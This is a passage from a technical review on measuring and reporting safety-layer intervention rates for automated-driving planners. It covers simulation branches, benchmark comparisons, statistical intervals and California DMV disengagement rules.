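The most serious limit of branching is that the result depends on how simulated road users react. Suppose a planner proposes moving into a lane at 10 metres per second, 12 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 15. The layer rejects the proposal, and engineers run the branch with different assumptions about the vehicle behind:

| Vehicle behind | What happens in the branch |
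|---|---|
| Follows its recording at a constant 15 m/s | Collision after 2.4 s |
| Brakes at 3 m/s² after 1 s | Stays 2.8 m behind the car |
| Brakes at 3 m/s² after 2 s | Collision |

With a reaction time of one second, the gap shrinks by 5 metres before the vehicle brakes and by another 4.2 metres while it slows to 10 metres per second. With a reaction time of two seconds, only 2 metres remain when braking starts, which is less than the 4.2 metres needed. The same intervention is therefore necessary in two of these simulations and unnecessary in the third.

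Published collision rates vary in a similar way. *nuPlan-R* reports that Diffusion Planner's collision rate in eight-second simulations was 1.45% with the paper's learned traffic model, 2.33% with IDM traffic, and 8.92% with a model that generates all the vehicles' movements in advance and never updates them. Dauner and colleagues describe vehicles that replay their recorded movements as too aggressive, because they ignore the planner's car, and IDM vehicles as unrealistically passive. Replayed traffic would therefore tend to make interventions look more necessary than they are, and passive traffic would tend to make them look less necessary.

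Engineers can deal with this by running every branch in several kinds of traffic. A collision in all of them is strong evidence that the intervention was needed, while a collision in only one depends on which traffic the engineers chose.

Even in a perfect simulator, branches that start only where the safety layer intervened can't reveal dangers it missed. A branch without a collision also doesn't prove that the intervention was unnecessary, since it may still have been justified by the worst that other road users could lawfully have done.

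### Which published systems run these tests

Few teams publish more than two of the four runs. The table covers five studies and counts a rule-based planner as a fallback if it could drive the car by itself:

| Study | Planner alone | Planner with rules or layer | Trivial planner with layer | Fallback alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyNet | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Dauner and colleagues, PDM-Hybrid | A similar network | Yes | No | Yes |
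| *Mosaic* | Only with the planner's own safety check | Yes | No | Rule-based planner only |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Look, UniAD on HUGSIM | Only with UniAD's own collision optimiser | No | No | Yes, sixteen versions |

SafetyNet's tests with poorly trained planners come close to the trivial-planner run, since some of those planners hardly drove at all. Pek's test of a verified layer with a planner that ignored traffic served much the same purpose. *AutoAgent0* compares several planners with and without its layer, which shows how much of the gap between planners remains when the layer is added.

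Of the five studies in the table, *Mosaic* comes closest to a full set. Its developers ran each planner by itself with the shared safety check and emergency stop, and then both planners together with and without the check. These are the results in reactive traffic on Val14:

| Configuration | Score | At-fault collisions | Scenarios with a score of zero | Steps with emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
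| PDM-Closed with the check | 92.37 | 17 | 28 | 0.14% |
| FlowDrive\* with the check | 93.37 | 15 | 23 | 0.31% |
| Both, without the check | 92.82 | 40 | 38 | None |
| Both, with the check | 94.18 | 16 | 17 | 0.12% |

Adding FlowDrive\* to PDM-Closed raises the score by 1.81 points and leaves the number of collisions almost unchanged. The check prevents collisions, and the learned planner mostly improves the rest of the driving. FlowDrive\* scores a point higher than PDM-Closed on this benchmark even though it triggers emergency braking more than twice as often.

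On interPlan, FlowDrive\* scored 44.1, PDM-Closed scored 42.7 and the combination scored 54.1. In the ten scenarios that require avoiding crashed cars, both planners scored zero separately and 29.8 together. The planners' separate scores don't add up to the combined score, and a planner that scores zero alone can still improve the combination.

*Mosaic* also shows one example that works like a branch. A vehicle turns left across the car's path, the check rejects both planners' proposals, and the car brakes and passes safely behind. In the same scenario without the check, the car collides. Repeating this comparison for every intervention would show how many were necessary.

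*Mosaic* doesn't test a trivial planner with the same check, which would show how much of the 94.18 can be reached without any real planning. Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle, since the full system needs about 2 seconds per scenario, or 37 minutes for the whole benchmark, and a planner that only holds its lane would need less.

Other researchers avoid the problem by comparing networks only with networks. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) leaves out planners whose scores rely heavily on rule-based corrections, and *G2DP* lists networks separately from the same networks with refinement. This ranks networks fairly but doesn't show how they would perform with a particular safety layer. *PlanRL* (2026) tests two learned planners in CARLA with and without an added rule, which directly measures the rule's effect on each planner.

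## How should intervention rates be reported?

An intervention rate means little without the amount of driving behind it, the seriousness of the interventions and the settings of the safety layer. Three documents recommend or require parts of a fuller report. Zhong and colleagues, who tested a safety layer on a simulated robot arm, treat fallback frequency as a standard measure. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, by Topan, Anand and colleagues, explains how the chipmaker wants developers to gather safety evidence for automated vehicles. *Order to Adopt* contains the rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in 2026 for companies testing such vehicles on public roads. The remaining items in this checklist follow from the results in earlier sections.

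### A minimal report

| Item | What to report | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Safety outcome | Collision rate beside the intervention rate | Published: Zhong and colleagues |
| Exposure | Raw counts and two rates, one per step or hour and one per run or kilometre | Evidence |
| Duration and severity | Time under the fallback, longest intervention, loss of speed, hardest braking | Partly published: California DMV |
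| Causes | A count for each cause, including solver and map errors | Published: California DMV, for system failures |
| Justified share | The share, and the test that decided it | Evidence |
| Layer's settings | Reaction time, assumed braking, prediction method, seconds checked ahead | Evidence |
| Scenario selection | How the team chose the scenarios, and a rate for each type | Partly published: Topan and colleagues |
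| Uncertainty | Number of independent runs and a 95% interval | Published: Zhong and colleagues, Topan and colleagues |
| Control runs | Scores of the planner alone, with the layer, a trivial planner with the layer, and the fallback alone | Partly published: Zhong and colleagues |

The robot-arm test shows why collisions and interventions should be reported together. Adding the safety layer cut the share of episodes with a collision from 18% to 4%. But the robot got stuck in 17% of episodes, up from 12%, and it completed about as many tasks as before. The fallback has four levels: stop, back up, plan again and call a human. Zhong and colleagues recommend reporting a separate frequency for each level, but their results table gives only one fallback figure, so a reader can't tell how often the robot merely stopped.

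Papers should report intervention rates with at least two denominators, because neither rate can be calculated from the other, as the cruise-control test showed. Readers can calculate other rates if the paper also gives the raw counts of altered steps, separate interventions and affected runs, along with total time and distance.

The duration and severity of an intervention matter because an emergency stop may count as only one rejected attempt. Reporting causes, as the Munich list does, lets readers work out what the rate would be after a repair, such as a better solver.

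A report that gives the share of justified interventions should state its test for "justified", because every intervention looks unjustified in hindsight when accident-free driving is replayed. It should also give the number of doubtful cases, such as the 18 Munich rejections due to uncertain perception, which could be classed as justified or unjustified.

Papers should give the layer's settings for each test, not just once. Pek and Althoff list more than twenty, including the assumption that pedestrians move at no more than 2 metres per second. But their list limits the car's own speed to 15 metres per second, and the recorded route includes country roads with a speed limit of 27.8. The replay presumably used other values for some settings, which the paper doesn't give. A report should also state whether the team fixed the settings before the test, because a team can lower its rate by adjusting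 the layer to the test scenarios.

For the control runs, Zhong and colleagues tested the robot's planner with and without the safety layer. They also tested a nearly trivial planner that chose at random among the original planner's candidate actions, with the layer on. It finished only 31% of tasks, but it collided in 7% of episodes, compared with 9% for a learned ranking of the same candidates without the layer. A reader who saw only the collision rates would have preferred the random choice.

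### Intervals over drives, not attempts

Successive verification attempts are not independent, because the safety layer checks almost the same traffic again a fraction of a second later. Treating them as independent makes a rate look much more precise than it is.

The Munich drive had 101 rejections in 6,157 attempts, a rate of 1.64%. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval would run from 1.3% to 2.0%. But a single vehicle in a parking area caused seven of the rejections. If all the rejections came in groups of seven, the drive would contain about 14 separate events. A count of 14 has a 95% interval of roughly 7.7 to 23.5 events, or a rejection rate of 0.9% to 2.7%.

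Even the wider interval accounts only for random variation within one drive. Traffic, weather and drivers also vary from day to day, and a single drive, in this case the worst of four, cannot show by how much.

With several drives of similar length, engineers can calculate the rate for each one and then use

mean ± t × s / √M

where M is the number of drives, s is the standard deviation of their rates, and t is a factor from a statistical table (3.18 for four drives and about 2 for thirty or more). Suppose the four Munich drives had rates of 0.6%, 0.9%, 1.1% and 1.6%. Only the last resembles a published figure, and the others are invented. The mean is 1.05%, and the interval runs from 0.4% to 1.7%. With forty drives and the same spread, it would run from 0.9% to 1.2%.

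If the drives differ in length, engineers can use resampling instead. They draw whole drives at random, allowing repeats, until they have as many as in the original set, then divide the total rejections by the total attempts. They repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. All attempts from one drive stay together, so the method accounts for their correlation. It works poorly with only a few drives.

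Simulated runs can also resemble one another. If engineers run ten scenes 100 times each with different random seeds, they learn a lot about those ten scenes and much less about others. To draw conclusions about driving in general, they should resample the scenes.

The Wilson interval, a standard formula for percentages, is enough for the share of runs with an intervention if the runs are independent. For the 140 of 180 cruise-control runs, it gives a range of 71% to 83%. Zhong and colleagues use the same formula for their 600 episodes per configuration, which cover ten tasks. At an observed rate of 12%, the margin is about 2.6 percentage points either way.

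Intervals also help keep readers from making too much of small differences. The robot's fallback rate was 8% with the full system and 11% with the layer alone. If these are shares of episodes, as the table's caption indicates, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time if the true rates were equal. Running both versions from the same starting situations and comparing the paired results would give a more precise comparison. Zhong and colleagues suggest such a test for their success rates.

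### When no intervention occurs

A test without interventions does not show that the rate is zero. If each run has a probability p of containing an intervention, the probability that n independent runs contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It is too high for small numbers of runs, as the table shows:

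| Runs, none with an intervention | Exact upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Above 100% |
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

Four drives without an intervention are therefore compatible with a rate of one intervention every two drives. The same rule applies to distance if interventions occur independently at a steady rate. After one 17-kilometre drive without an intervention, the upper limit is 3/17 per kilometre, or one intervention every 5.7 kilometres.

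Topan and colleagues apply the rule to safety targets. To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in 20,000 hours, a developer needs about 60,000 hours without one. If one failure occurs, the factor rises from 3 to about 4.7, and the developer needs roughly 95,000 hours.

The upper limit applies only to driving conditions like those in the test. For the second network that Prebet and colleagues trained, 1,000 runs without a crash give an upper limit of 0.3% on the crash rate, but those runs rarely or never included the situations in which the network chose an unsafe action.

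### Benchmarks chosen for difficulty

Benchmark designers often pick difficult scenarios because ordinary driving rarely tests a planner. An intervention rate pooled over such a set depends on the mix of scenarios they chose, so it can be several times higher than the rate on the road and can even rank two planners in the wrong order.

Suppose two planners drive with the same safety layer, and the benchmark gives equal time to three types of scenario. These figures, which are invented, show the share of time under the fallback:

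| Scenario type | Planner A | Planner B | Share of benchmark | Share of road driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | 0.1% | 0.3% | One third | 85% |
| Crossing a junction | 2% | 2% | One third | 13% |
| Merging in dense traffic | 10% | 6% | One third | 2% |
| **Average, benchmark mix** | **4.0%** | **2.8%** | | |
| **Average, road mix** | **0.55%** | **0.64%** | | |

Planner B needs the fallback less often on the benchmark but more often on the road. The collision results from Cao and colleagues reversed similarly after weighting.

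To convert benchmark results into a road rate, engineers multiply the intervention rate for each type of driving by that type's share of real driving, then add the products. The result depends on those shares. If merging made up 4% of driving and lane-following 83%, the two planners would have nearly equal rates of 0.74% and 0.75%. If a report gives the rate for each type, readers can calculate a road rate for the mix of driving in their own city.

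Difficult scenarios are still worth oversampling. In this example, 1,000 minutes of randomly sampled driving would include only about 20 minutes of merging, too little for a reliable estimate, while the benchmark mix would include more than 300. Oversampling is a problem only when a paper publishes the pooled figure alone.

Topan and colleagues require the data for a statistical safety argument to match the driving that customers will do. A dataset with too many motorway miles can't support claims about urban junctions. To reduce the amount of simulation, a developer using their method collects 60,000 hours of ordinary driving and simulates only the parts relevant to the requirement, such as the junctions. All 60,000 hours still count in the denominator.

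They also warn of "risk transfer", in which the overall failure rate meets its target but the failures fall mostly on one group. Their example, from a book by the safety researcher Philip Koopman, is a vehicle that is safer than human drivers overall but mostly hits pedestrians in high-visibility vests. Similarly, a planner with an intervention rate of 0.5% could still need correcting at nearly every cyclist, which is another reason to report the rate by type.

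### California's disengagement reports

From 2014, California required companies testing automated vehicles to publicly report a related measure, the number of disengagements, or times automated driving was switched off. The California Code of Regulations, under *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, counted only cases where the technology had failed or where safety required the test driver to take control immediately. For driverless vehicles, the second case covered any deactivation that safety required.

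Each annual report had to give the road type, the cause in plain language, and who or what had switched the system off for each disengagement, along with the miles each vehicle drove every month. The rule did not require companies to report how serious a disengagement was or what would have happened without it. It also did not cover interventions by safety layers, because when a layer rejects a trajectory and brakes, the vehicle is still driving itself and no disengagement occurs.

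Apple's reports show how loosely companies could define a disengagement. According to MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019), Apple's cars drove 24,604 miles between April 2017 and June 2018. Drivers took over 40,198 times and the software disengaged 36,359 times, or about three disengagements per mile. From July 2018, Apple reported only "important disengagements". Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, published Apple's definition of these as disengagements in situations that might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation. Apple counted 28 in 56,135 miles, or about one every 2,005 miles.

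The reported rate per mile fell by a factor of about 6,000 when the definition changed. Improvements in the cars could plausibly explain at most a small part of that drop.

Apple's comparison with its rivals also depended on which disengagements were counted. 9to5Mac reported one disengagement every 1.1 miles for Apple, a figure that mixes months under both definitions, and one every 11,154 miles for Waymo, a rate about 10,000 times lower. Waymo's rate was between five and six times lower than Apple's rate of "important" disengagements, and even that comparison assumes that Waymo used a similar threshold.

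Before Apple changed its own count, it sent the DMV a letter in 2017 asking it to amend or clarify the definition because companies were reporting inconsistently. MacRumors describes the letter in *Apple Asks California DMV to Make Changes to Autonomous Vehicle Testing Policies* (2017).

Consumer Watchdog objected to vague causes in the 2017 reports, such as "unwanted maneuver" and "perception discrepancies", and the DMV obtained more detail in eight supplementary reports. The Robot Report, a trade publication, described complaints that the definition of a disengagement was vague enough for companies to leave some events out of the following year's data, and that the figures did not account for how difficult the driving was.

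The DMV eventually agreed that the count was of little use. In February 2026 it published the last annual reports, which were not designed for comparing companies, according to the accompanying release, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). The reports excluded vehicles operating under deployment permits, which cover commercial service.

California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the department dropped the reporting requirement because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The text of the old rule covered only failures and safety-related takeovers, but the document, written after the rule had been in place for more than a decade, describes it as covering any deactivation of automated driving, including precautionary and routine ones.

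### The rules since 2026

The DMV announced the replacement in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) on 28 April. The new reporting duties begin 120 days after the rules take effect, which would be late August if they took effect on that day. For vehicles in testing, companies now submit monthly reports on four subjects:

| Subject | What companies report |
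|---|---|
| System failures with a test driver on board | Every takeover in response to a failure, with time, place and cause |
| Immobilised driverless vehicles | Time, place, length of the stop, and how the vehicle was moved |
| Hard braking | Trigger, distance and closing speed, loss of speed, and highest braking rate |
| Distance | Miles that each vehicle drove in automated mode |

A system failure is a malfunction that prevents the automated system from driving reliably. Companies have to report every takeover that follows one, even if their own simulation shows that the failure would have been harmless without the takeover. But companies still decide what counts as driving "reliably", so they could stretch the definition again.

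The braking rule leaves much less room for interpretation. A company must report any event in which the automated system brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 m/s, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. The company must also name the object that triggered the braking, or state that the system recognised none. Braking without a recognised object is a useful sign of an unjustified intervention.

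This is the closest the rules come to measuring a safety layer, but they would miss many interventions. With the settings that Pek and Althoff list for their BMW, the layer brakes at no more than 4 m/s², so it could stop the car at every junction without causing a reportable event. *Mosaic*'s emergency stop, at 8 m/s², would normally be reportable on a fast enough road. The rules also leave out swerves and don't distinguish braking that the planner proposed from braking that a layer imposed.

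### What standards and developers publish

Topan and colleagues base their safety argument on four industry standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics and software, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed, ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in vehicles, and UL 4600 covers the structured argument that a vehicle is safe. They say the standards provide the framework for the argument, while the numerical targets come from analysing each system and the conditions it will drive in.

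One of their example targets, which in effect limits unjustified interventions, allows an automatic emergency braking system one false activation at high speed per 10,000 hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 30,000 hours without such an activation. According to Topan and colleagues, replaying recorded sensor data is enough for the test because the activation itself is the failure, so what the car would have done next doesn't matter. That argument holds for rare false alarms, but replay has the problems described earlier when a layer intervenes often.

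They also account for counting errors. Their automated analysers deliberately flag too many events, and people then review these to remove the false alarms. Developers have to measure the accuracy of such tools and allow for it in the final figure. For a safety layer, this would mean measuring and publishing how reliably the reviewers separated justified from unjustified interventions, for example by having two people label the same sample independently.

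The document sets out targets and methods but gives no measured intervention rate for NVIDIA's own driving system. The testing organisation TÜV Rheinland assessed the company's safety planning for a system meant to drive without human supervision, but not how often its fallback acts. SafetyNet's 7.9%, from 2021, appears to be the only figure a developer of learned planners has published for the share of driving time under a fallback on public roads. That figure would meet only half of one of the nine items in the checklist above.
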